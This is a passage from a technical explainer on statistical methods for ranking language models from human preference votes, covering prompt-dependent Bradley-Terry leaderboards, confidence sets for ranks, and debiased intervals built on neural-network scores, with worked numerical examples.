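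The average score and the average win rate disagree because a win probability can't exceed 100%. Raising a lead from 4 to 8 doubles its contribution to the average score but raises the chance of winning only from 98.2% to 99.97%. A neural network may well output such extreme leads on a few prompts, and the votes provide little evidence of whether 4 or 8 is right. These errors affect the average score much more than the average win rate.

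In a less extreme case, from simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, a router that knows each user's tastes gains 0.81 in average log-odds over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A router with that same advantage on every prompt would win 69% of votes, but this router's advantage varies, so it wins only 65%.

Researchers have not agreed on which quantity to estimate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) estimates the average score over prompts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the whole population of votes, with every pair of models weighted equally. These scores are close to what refitting produces. Two leaderboards built from the same votes could therefore rank two models in opposite orders, and both could be correct by their own definitions.

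Refitting can lose information because averages of Bradley-Terry probabilities usually don't follow a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, and the scores of A, B and C are (1, 0, −1) on the first, (−1, 1, 0) on the second and (0, −1, 1) on the third. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 52.7% of the time. The refitted scores are all equal, so they don't show this cycle. When pairs get equal weight, the refitted order is the order of the models' average win rates against all the others. Adding or removing a few competitors can change that order, so the predicted win rate between two finalists is a better guide for choosing between them.

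Frick and colleagues found that these leaderboards came close to their best accuracy with only 100 to 250 prompts. The constructed example shows why so few are enough. A's chance of beating B is 59.9% on non-coding prompts and 33.2% on coding prompts, so the average over 100 prompts drawn at random from an equal mix has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Getting the same precision from actual votes on this pair would take about 1,400 of them, because each vote is only a win or a loss. However, that standard error reflects only the random choice of prompts. If P2L is wrong about SQL, adding more SQL prompts will not fix it, and the scores come with no confidence interval from which the user could tell that they are unreliable.

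### Strengths, weaknesses and personal taste

The same procedure gives a profile of each model. Frick and colleagues sort prompts into categories, compute a leaderboard for each one, and see where a model ranks above or below its overall position. A developer could use this to check whether a new version has become worse at something while improving on average. The procedure also works for categories with too few votes to fit a separate leaderboard, such as SQL for a recently added model, although the estimate then relies heavily on what the network learned from other prompts and other models. Such a profile is not a substitute for testing the model on the category itself.

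A leaderboard built from a user's own past prompts reflects the kind of work they do but not their taste in answers, because two people who type the same prompt get the same scores. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that taste has the larger effect. When a simulated router chose among ten finished answers, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 54% of the time using only the prompt and 65% of the time when it also used the user's preferences. Users differed most in their preferences for links, emoji and tables.

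These figures probably overstate how much lasting taste matters. The data do not link votes by the same user, so the analysis has to infer the spread in taste from single votes by many people. If someone wants a table today and plain text tomorrow, the analysis may count that as a difference between two people. It also describes the prompt with just three numbers, and a richer description like P2L's might capture some of what the analysis attributes to the user.

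### Learning from automated judges

Arena's later router, Max, does a similar job to P2L, but Arena's *Introducing Max* gives no details of Max's architecture, so we can learn little about P2L's design from Max's results. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, by Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), offers the clearest comparison with later work. Its method is meant for cases with far fewer human votes and gets most of its information from "autoraters", language models that grade or compare answers.

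The method gives model m a score on prompt p according to rater r:

Ψ(m, p, r) = Σ_l Θ(m, l) A(p, l) Γ(r, l).

Each l stands for a hidden skill. Θ is how good the model is at it, A is how much the prompt calls for it, and Γ is how much the rater cares about it. Maia Polo and colleagues use ten skills. They first fit Θ, A and Γ to the autoraters' judgements. Then they keep Θ and A fixed and use human votes to estimate only the human rater's ten values of Γ and the cutoffs for ties. With so few numbers to estimate, a few thousand votes can be enough. The autoraters don't have to agree with people, as long as their judgements reveal the skills that people care about.

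For the Arena test, they used nearly 5,000 votes comparing ten models, along with 24 autoraters, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with different instructions. Their method predicted held-out votes better than a global Bradley-Terry-style model and better than a baseline built on P2L. That baseline took its description of each prompt from a 3-billion-parameter P2L model and learned everything else from the small set of votes. The P2L model dates from January 2025, before some of the ten language models existed, so its original scores could not have covered them all. The result shows that autoraters help when votes are scarce, but not that the new method would beat a P2L model trained on a million votes for the same models.

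The new method learns a prompt's numbers from judgements of answers to that prompt, so someone has to generate and grade answers before the method can rank models on that prompt. This makes it better suited to evaluation than to routing.

The fitted scores describe models' strengths in more detail than an overall ranking does. On Arena prompts, Llama 3.3 70B was statistically better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of prompts, and the two were statistically indistinguishable on another 25%. If the two models were equally good, errors alone would favor Llama on about 2.5% of prompts, so the 7.8% is probably not all noise. But the intervals all depend on the same few estimated numbers, so an error in one of them could affect many prompts at once. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that intervals computed from all the votes can be too narrow.

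They also tested image generators and needed only 10% of the human judgements, fewer than two per prompt. Many of the prompts on which Google's Imagen clearly beat Muse involved rendering text, while a substantial share of those that favored Muse involved counting objects.

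## Confidence sets for ranks at a given prompt

P2L does not give confidence intervals for its scores. For the linear model with a few prompt features, they can be computed with standard statistical theory, which Avelar Menendez and colleagues use to measure the uncertainty of ranks. Their method gives each model a rank confidence set, which lists the ranks the model may hold on a given prompt, instead of a single estimated rank. For example, the set {1} means that the votes place the model first, and {2, 3} means that it could be second or third.

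### Why each model's own interval is not enough

The rank of model i at prompt x is one plus the number of models with higher scores there:

r_i(x) = 1 + #{j : θ_j(x) > θ_i(x)}.

A small error in a model's estimated score can change its rank even when it barely changes the predicted win rates. Suppose A's true lead over B is 0.01, so that A wins 50.25% of the votes between them. If the lead is underestimated by 0.02, A's predicted win rate falls only to 49.75%, but B is ranked above A. If ten models' scores all lie within 0.02 of each other, an error of 0.02 in one score can move that model from first place to last.

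An obvious way to express this uncertainty is to check which models' confidence intervals overlap. Arena does this to compute the "rank spread" it publishes beside each score. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals are entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals are not entirely below its own.

For a single pair of models, requiring their confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether their scores differ. If two independent scores each have standard error s, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. But the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.41s, so its 95% interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.77s. A gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore statistically significant even though the two scores' intervals overlap.

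With many models, the rule instead produces too many false separations, because it does not adjust for the number of comparisons. Suppose all the models are equally good, so that any separation is false. With two models, the intervals separate about 0.6% of the time. With eight models, at least one pair separates about 10% of the time, and with 100 models, at least one pair almost certainly does.

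Bradley-Terry scores add a further problem, since a model's interval depends on the convention that fixes the level of the scores. In the constructed example, suppose the standard errors of the differences in coding scores are 0.20 for A−B and A−C, and 0.25 for B−C. If A is the reference model, with its score set to zero, B's interval runs from 0.31 to 1.09 and lies above both of the others, so B ranks first. If C is the reference, the same votes give B an interval from 0.31 to 1.29 and A an interval from −0.29 to 0.49. These overlap, so B might be second.

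One could widen the individual intervals until they cover all the scores at once with 95% probability. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a related method for Bradley-Terry scores, slightly widening the intervals of a model's competitors before checking for overlap. But confidence sets for ranks tend to be wider than necessary when they are built from individual intervals. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) proves this for two items, and for any number of items with equally precise, independent estimates. In the paper's simulations, these sets were usually much wider than sets built from intervals for the differences between scores.

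Resampling the ranks does not work either. An analyst using this method, as the OECD has for its PISA school tests, recomputes the ranking on many resampled data sets and reports the range of ranks that each item takes. Suppose A is the best of many models by a tiny margin. Some other model probably did clearly better than A in the original sample by luck, so it also tends to beat A in the resampled data sets. A then rarely comes first, and its range can leave out its true rank. Mogstad and colleagues prove that when more than two items are tied, the coverage of such ranges falls below the stated level and approaches zero as the number of tied items grows.

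Their own solution uses the fact that a model's rank depends only on the signs of its score differences with other models. They build intervals that cover all the relevant differences at once, then count how many competitors are clearly above the model and how many are clearly below it.

### The procedure at one prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues apply this idea to scores that depend on the prompt. For a chosen prompt x and M models, their procedure has five steps:

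1. **Estimate the covariance of the coefficients.** Draw votes at random from the data, with replacement, refit the model, and repeat many times. The refits give a matrix Σ that contains the variance of each intercept and slope, and the extent to which their errors move together.
2. **Compute the score differences and their standard errors.** Let r_ij(x) be the row of numbers that a vote between i and j at prompt x would have in the regression. The estimated difference is r_ij(x)·β, with the fitted coefficients as β, and its standard error is se_ij(x) = √(r_ij(x)ᵀ Σ r_ij(x)).
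3. **Simulate the critical value.** Draw random errors e for the coefficients from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. In each draw, compute |r_ij(x)·e| / se_ij(x) for every pair and keep the largest value. The critical value t is the number that 95% of these maxima stay below.
4. **Form the intervals.** Each difference gets the interval r_ij(x)·β ± t·se_ij(x). A pair is resolved if its interval excludes zero.
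5. **Count.** If a models are resolved above model i and b models are resolved below it, the rank confidence set of i is {1 + a, …, M − b}.

The bootstrap in step 1 avoids the problem with resampled ranks because it estimates only the covariance of the coefficients, which don't jump the way ranks do. The convention used to set the level of the scores doesn't matter because it cancels out of every difference between scores.

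Step 3 uses t instead of the usual 1.96, which is the right multiplier for a single difference. The largest of several errors tends to exceed any particular one, so t grows with the number of pairs. Simulating the maximum also accounts for how the errors are related. For example, an error in A's score affects both A−B and A−C.

The pairs needed in step 3 depend on the question. A **marginal** confidence set, for one model's rank, needs only the pairs that include that model, while **simultaneous** sets, which support statements about the whole ranking, need all pairs. With ten models and equally precise, independent estimates, t is about 2.69 for a marginal set and 3.16 for simultaneous sets. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, resolving a given difference takes about 2.6 times as many votes at t = 3.16 as at t = 1.96. With 100 models, t is about 4.3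 for simultaneous sets, which takes nearly five times as many votes as 1.96.

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes an R package that computes confidence sets for ranks from a list of estimates and their covariance matrix. The package includes a stepwise method that sets aside the comparisons already resolved, computes a smaller critical value for the rest, and repeats until no more can be resolved. The resulting sets are never wider than the single-step sets. Avelar Menendez and colleagues use the single-step version, so some of their sets may be wider than necessary.

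### The three models again

Suppose A, B and C have the same fitted scores as in the constructed example, the standard errors are the same as before for both kinds of prompt, and step 3 gives a critical value of 2.35 for all three pairs. About 100 direct votes between two models would give a standard error of 0.20.

| Difference | Standard error | Coding | Non-coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A − B | 0.20 | −0.7 (−1.17 to −0.23) | 0.4 (−0.07 to 0.87) |
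| A − C | 0.20 | 0.1 (−0.37 to 0.57) | 0.8 (0.33 to 1.27) |
| B − C | 0.25 | 0.8 (0.21 to 1.39) | 0.4 (−0.19 to 0.99) |

On coding prompts, B is resolved above both A and C, so its set is {1}. A and C are not resolved against each other, so both have the set {2, 3}.

On non-coding prompts, the only resolved pair is A and C, with A above C. This excludes rank 3 from A's set and rank 1 from C's, leaving {1, 2} for A and {2, 3} for C. B is not resolved from either model, so its set is {1, 2, 3}. Three complete orders remain possible: A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C.

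With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval for A−B on non-coding prompts would run from 0.01 to 0.79, which would resolve A above B and shrink A's set to {1}. That is correct here, but the same rule would produce too many false claims. It would resolve at least one pair about 12% of the time among three equally good models, and more than half the time among ten. The stepwise refinement doesn't help because A−B is only 2.0 standard errors from zero, and the critical value would stay above 2.0. Resolving a true lead of 0.4 takes about 145 direct votes with a multiplier of 2.35, compared with 100 at 1.96.

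The sets also show which models could hold a given rank. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which ranks language models separately for each task, sorts them into those certain to be in the top K, those certain not to be, and those still unresolved. On non-coding prompts, A is certain to be in the top two at the 95% level. C is ruled out for first place, but A and B are both still possible.

### What the coverage theorems guarantee

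Avelar Menendez and colleagues prove that, as the number of votes grows, the intervals from step 4 contain all the true score differences at prompt x with probability at least 95%. When they do, every resolved pair is in the right order. At least a models are then truly above model i and at least b are below it, so its rank must lie in the set. A marginal set therefore contains its model's true rank with probability at least 95%, and simultaneous sets contain all the true ranks at once with at least that probability.

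Actual coverage is often higher than 95%. When the models are well separated, the procedure orders every pair correctly given enough data, so the sets almost always contain the true ranks. Coverage drops to about 95% only when models are tied. Mogstad and colleagues show that, in their general setting, the guarantee also holds when scores are arbitrarily close together, where resampled ranks fail.

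The theorems assume that the number of models and features stays fixed as the number of votes grows. They also require a connected comparison graph, bounded features and scores, and enough variation in the prompts to estimate every slope. On average, each additional vote must keep adding information about all the coefficients.

The proofs also rely on two conditions that are less likely to hold in practice. The first is that votes are independent, but votes from the same conversation are not. Resampling whole conversations in step 1 would be a simple way to allow for this. The second is that the linear model gives the right win probability at every prompt. If the effects of the tags are not additive, the intervals will shrink around the wrong value as votes accumulate, and the rank sets can become narrow and incorrect.

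### Ten models on Arena

In their main application, which has ten models and ten tags, Avelar Menendez and colleagues report a marginal 95% set for each model's rank on prompts with exactly one tag, 100 sets in all. Most are wide. A set contains 6.75 of the ten possible ranks on average, and 77 sets contain at least six. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving |
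| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1–4 | 2–7 | 2–9 | 1–8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1–6 | 2–9 | 2–9 | 1–8 |
| Grok-4 | 3–8 | 1–2 | 1 | 6–10 |
| Qwen-Max | 1–4 | 2–9 | 6–10 | 1–8 |
| Amazon Nova | 9–10 | 10 | 2–10 | 1–10 |

Only two of the 100 sets contain a single rank. Grok-4 is first on prompts tagged only with specificity, and Amazon Nova is last on prompts tagged only with creativity. Specificity is also the only tag for which only one model could be first. For problem solving, eight of the ten models could be first, including Amazon Nova, whose set contains all ten ranks.

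The sets are narrower for some combinations of tags. On the six-tag mix that represents complex coding work, Grok-4's set is {10} and Qwen-Max's is {1, 2, 3}. On a creative mix, Grok-4's set is {1} and Qwen-Max's runs from 4 to 10. (The text of the paper lists four tags for the creative mix, including specificity, while the caption of its figure lists only two, so it is not entirely clear which prompts this result describes.)

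These two reversals are the best evidence in the study that rankings change with the prompt. Grok-4's sets for the two mixes have no rank in common, and Qwen-Max's don't either. Each set misses the true rank at most 5% of the time, so both of a model's sets contain the true ranks at least 90% of the time. The paper also describes a large decline for Qwen-Max, from an estimated rank of 4 on prompts with no tags to 10 on prompts tagged with specificity. But the sets for those prompts, 1–8 and 6–10, overlap, so its rank may not have changed.

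Avelar Menendez and colleagues also call ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 "robust generalists" because both have estimated ranks in the top five for every tag. The confidence sets support this only weakly, because DeepSeek-R1's set extends to eighth or ninth place for five of the ten tags.

If the tag effects are additive, Grok-4's last place on the coding mix is too clear to be due to chance in which votes were sampled. We cannot tell from the width of the confidence set whether the effects are additive.

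Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest that the coding sets are narrower because coding prompts received more votes or because the models are easier to tell apart on them. They attribute the wider creative sets to more subjective and varied preferences, though the amount of data could also explain the difference. The standard error at x tends to be smallest for prompts that resemble many in the data and can be large for unusual combinations of tags. Comparing the standard errors for the two mixes would help separate these explanations, because scarce votes increase the standard errors, while disagreement among voters mainly reduces the score differences.

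Confidence sets for ranks are often wide when many competitors are close together. Mogstad and colleagues examined 397 census tracts in the Seattle area, where a housing program had selected the top third by estimated income mobility as places to help families move to. Of the 78,606 pairs of tracts, only about 30% differ significantly even without correcting for the number of comparisons. After the correction, any tract could still belong to the true top third. The sets for national reading scores were much more informative, with Estonia, which had the highest average, having a simultaneous set of 1–6 among 36 countries.

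### What happens on very long prompts

A second application uses prompt length as the only feature and covers five older models from an Arena release of about 55,000 votes. Its confidence sets are simultaneous. The last column gives the point estimate for Vicuna-7b, the smallest of the five.

| Tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-7b, estimated rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
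| 50 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| 300 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 1–5 | 2 |
| 600 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1 |

For short prompts, the votes nearly determine the whole ranking. By 300 tokens, the confidence set for Vicuna-7b includes every rank. Its point estimate keeps rising with prompt length, and beyond 455 tokens the fitted scores rank it first, ahead of both versions of GPT-4, even for prompts that exceed its context window. The rank sets avoid this mistake because, from 1,127 tokens onward, they leave the order of every pair of models undetermined.

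Avelar Menendez and colleagues explain the pattern with a result about extreme prompts. For a single feature such as length x, the difference between two models is

(β_0i − β_0j) + x(β_i − β_j).

As x grows, the second term dominates the difference, and its error dominates the standard error. The ratio of the difference to its standard error therefore approaches the same ratio for the difference in slopes. So we can distinguish two models on very long prompts only if their difference in slopes is distinguishable from zero, and in this data none of the slope differences are.

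For example, suppose one model leads another by 0.8 at a prompt length of zero, with a standard error of 0.1, and its lead shrinks by 0.1 per 100 tokens, with a standard error of 0.08. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the lead is 5.5 standard errors at 100 tokens and 1.2 at 400. The estimated lead reaches zero at 800 tokens, and the second model leads on longer prompts. At 2,000 tokens it leads by 0.7 standard errors. Its lead never exceeds 1.25 standard errors at any prompt length, so the reversal in the estimated order is never significant.

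However, the sets for long prompts are wide partly because this example has few votes. With 16 times as many, all the standard errors would be a quarter as large, and the second model's lead would approach 5 standard errors. Its confidence set would then contain only first place for every sufficiently long prompt, including lengths at which nobody had voted. The intervals account for sampling error in the slope but not for possible curvature in the relationship. A ranking at a given length is therefore reliable only if the set is narrow and there are votes on prompts of about that length.

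### One prompt at a time

The guarantee applies to one value of x at a time and, for marginal sets, to one model at a time. Readers of the Arena results see 100 sets at once. If each had exactly 95% coverage, five would miss the true rank on average, and nothing would indicate which ones. A reader who picks out the most striking of the 100 results, such as Grok-4's first place on specificity, has less than 95% assurance that it is correct. The same applies to the results on length, because Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculate the sets separately at each token count up to 2,000.

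The procedure also works for a list of prompts chosen in advance if step 3 takes the maximum over every pair of models at every prompt on the list. With ten models and ten tags, there are 450 differences, and the critical value would be at most about 3.9, compared with roughly 2.7 for one model on one tag. The intervals would be up to 44% wider, and some of the few clear results might disappear. *Low Rank for Rank* includes a version of its top-K sets that holds for all tasks at once, and similar corrections exist for comparisons over many domains.

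The guarantee also assumes that someone analyzes the votes once, after a number of votes that does not depend on the results. Anyone who checks a live leaderboard daily and announces a winner as soon as a pair is resolved will make false claims more than 5% of the time. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs rank sets that are meant to stay valid however often someone checks the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* provides simultaneous rank sets for cases where earlier votes influence which models people compare next, but it ranks models by global scores.

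Avelar Menendez and colleagues report no simulations of how often their sets contain the true ranks. Mogstad and colleagues tested their general method this way and found that it kept its stated coverage in small and large samples, with or without ties. But their simulations imitated estimates of income mobility for different places, not a logistic regression with 99 free parameters and possibly few votes for some combinations of tags. A direct test would treat the fitted Arena scores as the truth, simulate new votes on the same prompts, and count how often the resulting sets contain the known ranks. Repeating the test with interactions between tags added to the simulated scores would show how quickly coverage falls when the linear model is wrong.

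## Confidence intervals when a neural network supplies the scores

The rank sets described so far rely on a linear model with a few prompt features. Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L) uses a network with up to 7 billion parameters and outputs scores without intervals. Retraining it on hundreds of resampled data sets would take a lot of compute and still wouldn't account for bias, and a flexible network's scores can be biased as well as noisy. Actual votes can correct this bias, but only on average over many prompts. Intervals for a single prompt, or for every prompt in a domain, need stronger assumptions.

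### Three claims about two models

"A is better than B" can mean that A scores higher at one particular prompt, on average over a domain, or at every prompt in the domain. The table shows which model in the constructed example is truly better in each sense when half the prompts in the domain are about coding.

| Claim | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better at a given coding prompt | B, by 0.7 | A, by 0.1 | B, by 0.8 |
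| Better on average over the domain | B, by 0.15 | A, by 0.45 | B, by 0.6 |
| Better at every prompt in the domain | Neither | A | B |

A router needs claims about one prompt at a time, while a company choosing a single model needs claims about the average over prompts. Claims about every prompt are useful for ruling a model out, and here they rule out C for any prompt a user might ask.

We can estimate an average score from votes scattered over the domain, even if no two of them share a prompt. To estimate the scores at a single prompt, which usually has no votes, we have to assume something about how they relate to the scores at other prompts. A claim about every prompt needs such an assumption to hold throughout the domain.

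### Correcting a network's scores with votes

The plug-in estimate of A's average lead over B on coding prompts is the network's score for A minus its score for B, averaged over many coding prompts. Suppose this estimate is −0.5 but the true lead is −0.7. Errors in this direction are common because the techniques that keep a network from overfitting also smooth out some real differences between prompts.

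With 10,000 coding votes between A and B, an ordinary 95% interval would extend only about 0.04 on either side of the estimate, so an interval centered on −0.5 would miss the true value by a wide margin. More votes may not fix this. If the network's error shrinks more slowly than the interval, coverage gets worse as votes are added.

Debiasing compares the network's predictions with the votes. A lead of −0.5 means that A should win 37.75% of votes, but A actually wins 33.18%. To turn this gap in probability into a gap in score, divide it by the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p), which is 0.235 at the predicted probability:

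−0.5 + (0.3318 − 0.3775)/0.235 = −0.695.

The correction reduces the error from 0.2 to about 0.005. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original one, so a network that was off by 0.1 would leave about a quarter as much. Debiasing works with an imperfect network because only the square of the network's error, not the error itself, has to be negligible compared with the sampling error.

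When the predictions vary from prompt to prompt, each vote gets its own corrected lead,

θ_A(x) − θ_B(x) + (y − p)/(p(1 − p)),

where y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and the estimate is the average over all the votes. One vote per prompt is enough. But a single corrected lead is almost useless, since with p = 0.3775 a win for A adds 2.65 and a loss subtracts 1.61. Only the average is informative, so this method cannot produce an interval for one prompt.

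The correction also needs votes that the network has not trained on. A network that has memorized a vote predicts it almost perfectly, which leaves no visible error to correct. **Cross-fitting** solves this by splitting the votes into parts, for example three. The analyst trains the network on two parts and corrects it with the third, repeats this until each part has been used for the correction, and averages the results. For P2L, that would mean three training runs. Votes cast after a network's training ended could be used for the correction without any retraining, as long as prompts and voters' tastes had not changed much.

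### Using the votes on every pair

With 100 models on a leaderboard, an average pair gets only one in 4,950 votes, and some pairs get none. Votes on other pairs can help, because A's lead over B equals its lead over C plus C's lead over B. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, combine the corrections from every route between two models in the comparison graph. They estimate

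Q = E[1(X in Ω)(θ_i(X) − θ_j(X))],

where X is a randomly drawn prompt, Ω is the domain, and 1(X in Ω) equals 1 if the prompt belongs to the domain and 0 otherwise. If half of all prompts are about coding, Q for A and B on coding is 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.35. Dividing by the domain's share of prompts gives the average lead within it.

Along any route from i to j, the corrections for the individual pairs add up, just as the score differences do. Zhang and colleagues weight the routes using a random walk that starts at model i and moves between compared models until it reaches j. The probability of each step is proportional to p(1 − p) for the two models involved. This quantity is the Fisher information, which measures how much one vote reveals about a score difference. It is 0.25 for evenly matched models and 0.105 when one leads by 2, so the walk favors close matchups.

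An electrical circuit gives the same weights, so the walk does not need to be simulated. Each edge of the comparison graph becomes a wire with conductance p(1 − p), and one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j. The current in a wire equals the average net number of times the walk crosses that edge, and the voltage across the wire is the weight on that pair's prediction error.

The graph Laplacian, a matrix with a row and a column for each model, describes the circuit. The entry for two compared models is −p(1 − p), and each diagonal entry makes its row sum to zero. Multiplying the Laplacian by the list of voltages must give 1 for model i, −1 for model j and 0 for all other models.

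With three models, A, B and C, we can calculate the weights by hand. Suppose the network has learned nothing about coding and gives all three equal scores on coding prompts. Every predicted win probability is 1/2 and every conductance is 1/4. The rows of the Laplacian are (1/2, −1/4, −1/4), (−1/4, 1/2, −1/4) and (−1/4, −1/4, 1/2). For the difference between A and B, the voltages are 4/3 at A, −4/3 at B and 0 at C. As a check, the first row gives (1/2)(4/3) + (1/4)(4/3) − 0 = 1. The weights are the differences between these voltages.

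| Votes | Weight | Actual minus predicted win rate | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 8/3 | 0.332 − 0.5 = −0.168 | −0.449 |
| A against C | 4/3 | 0.525 − 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.033 |
| C against B | 4/3 | 0.310 − 0.5 = −0.190 | −0.253 |

The corrections add up to −0.67, so a single step from an estimate of zero comes within 0.03 of the true lead of −0.7. If nobody had compared A with B, all the current would flow through C, both remaining weights would be 4, and the correction would be −0.66.

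The circuit also gives the variance caused by the randomness of votes, which equals the resistance between the two models divided by the number of votes per pair. Each wire has a resistance of 4, so the direct route has resistance 4, the route through C has 8, and the two in parallel have 8/3. The votes involving C reduce the variance by a third compared with direct votes alone. With 100 coding votes per pair, the standard error is 0.16 instead of 0.20. A second, usually small part of the variance comes from the random choice of prompts.

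Zhang and colleagues prove that, for large samples and a dense enough comparison graph, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than the debiased one. But this minimum variance still depends on the number of votes inside the domain. If the scores are constant across coding prompts, as in the example, the part of the variance due to randomness in the votes is the same as for a separate Bradley-Terry fit to the coding votes. Votes on other prompts can improve the network's predictions, but they don't narrow the interval. Narrow topics such as SQL therefore still need a lot of votes in total. The advantage of debiasing is that the interval remains valid when scores vary within the domain.

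### How accurate the network has to be

For a fixed set of models, the network's typical error has to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of votes per compared pair. The squared error then shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), the rate at which the interval narrows. Many flexible learners can meet this condition if the scores are reasonably smooth functions of the prompt.

The requirements get stricter as the number of models grows. If M models compete and people compare a share s of all pairs, with N votes per compared pair, the theorem requires a mean squared error that shrinks faster than both 1/(M³s) and 1/(M√(MsN)). For the neural networks that Zhang and colleagues analyze, N must therefore grow faster than M². P2L's training data had 1.5 million votes on 130 models, an average of about 180 votes per pair, compared with an M² of 16,900. Arena's data are clearly much sparser than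 the theory assumes, although a condition on growth rates doesn't set a threshold for any particular data set.

In simulations with 20, 50 or 80 models, 500 to 2,000 votes per compared pair, and networks with ten hidden layers, the 95% intervals had coverage close to 95% in every setting. This held even with 80 models and 500 votes per pair, where N is far below M² = 6,400. Each setting had only 100 runs, so the measured coverage has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

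The simulated scores were probably much simpler than real ones. Every model's score was a multiple of the same function of the prompt, and even in the harder setting, which had 50 prompt features, that function depended only on the sum of those features. Debiasing made the estimates noticeably less variable in the harder setting but little different in the easier one, where the network was already accurate. The basic theory also assumes that every compared pair of models gets the same number of votes on the same mix of prompts, but Arena gives new models extra votes and its traffic changes over time.

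### Several domains, and prompts from elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues use a bootstrap to assess many claims at once, such as that a model beats each of its rivals in a domain, or that it beats one rival in each of several domains. They multiply the votes' contributions to the estimates by random normal numbers, record the largest resulting deviation among all the claims, and repeat this many times to find a critical value.

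In the last step of the procedure, the paper computes one p-value from the largest estimate and uses it to decide on all the claims together. If model A had a large lead in coding, this rule could also declare it ahead in law, where it might be behind. Comparing each estimate separately with the critical value avoids this problem.

A second extension is for users whose prompts differ from those in the voting data. It weights each vote by how common its prompt is among the user's prompts, divided by how common it is in the voting data. If coding makes up 10% of a publisher's prompts but half of the voting data, coding votes get a weight of 0.2 and other votes get a weight of 1.8. A's average lead over B is then 0.1 × (−0.7) + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.29, compared with −0.15 in the original mix. The publisher needs a sample of its own prompts but no new votes.

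The theory assumes these weights are known and bounded, but in practice someone has to estimate them. If a kind of prompt is 100 times as common at the company as on Arena, each vote on it gets a weight of 100, and a few votes can dominate the result. Reweighting can't help with prompts that never appear on Arena.

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on 100 questions from each of five medical and biological subjects in MMLU. They compared five models in pairs, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. Each pair answered each question 100 times, producing 500,000 judgements. GPT-4o was significantly better than the other models in every subject. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 generally beat LLaMA-1 and Alpaca, but differed significantly from each other only in college medicine.

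Zhang and colleagues found fewer significant differences when they kept only five of the ten pairs, connecting the models in a ring. The circuit predicts this because, with equal conductances, removing the other five edges doubles the resistance between neighbors in the ring and triples it between models that aren't neighbors.

They also reweighted the clinical knowledge questions to resemble college medicine, and the results closely matched those from the actual college medicine questions. Reweighting to resemble medical genetics worked poorly, since the clinical knowledge questions have less in common with that subject.

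The standard errors are too small if these results are meant to apply to other questions in the same subjects. The variance formula treats each judgement as if it had its own randomly drawn question, but there were only 500 questions, each with 1,000 judgements. As a result, the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of questions is too small by a factor of about 32. This would hardly be a problem on Arena, where most votes have their own prompt.

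### Win rates without the Bradley-Terry assumption

Indirect votes are useful only if log-odds really do add up along a chain of comparisons. If A tends to beat C and C tends to beat B, but B tends to beat A, the route through C pulls the estimate in the wrong direction. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* introduces a method, DMLRank, that does not need this assumption. It trains any suitable classifier to predict the outcome for each pair of models from the prompt. It then applies a formula F to the predicted probabilities μ(x) and estimates the average

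θ = E[F(μ(X))].

The analyst chooses F. One option is the Borda score, which is a model's average win rate against all the others. Another turns the probabilities into the Bradley-Terry scores that best match their log-odds. A third, rank centrality, scores each model by the share of time a user would spend with it if they kept switching between models according to the win probabilities. An analyst worried about weaknesses could instead use each model's win rate against its toughest opponent.

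DMLRank also uses votes to correct the predictions. For win rates, it divides each prediction error by the probability that the site chose that pair for that prompt. If A and B appear on 1% of prompts, each of their votes counts 100 times, which makes up for the prompts on which nobody compared them. The method doesn't need to divide the error by p(1 − p), because the error already has the right units.

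Because DMLRank does not make the Bradley-Terry assumption, it cannot use votes comparing A and B with C to estimate how A does against B. Every pair must therefore have some chance of appearing on every kind of prompt. When that chance is very small, the weights become large and the estimates unstable. One variant does make the assumption, and it weights the errors with a graph Laplacian, much like the Fisher random walk. In simulations, this variant was the most accurate when the assumption held, but the general version was better when it did not.

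The simulations also show that plug-in intervals can fail badly. They used five prompt features and three possible outcomes (win, loss or tie), with boosted decision trees as the classifier. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which 95% intervals covered the true values.

| Target | Intervals | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average win rate | Plug-in | 17 | 20 | 15 |
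| Average win rate | Debiased | 94 | 95 | 97 |
| Bradley-Terry score | Plug-in | 9 | 7 | 5 |
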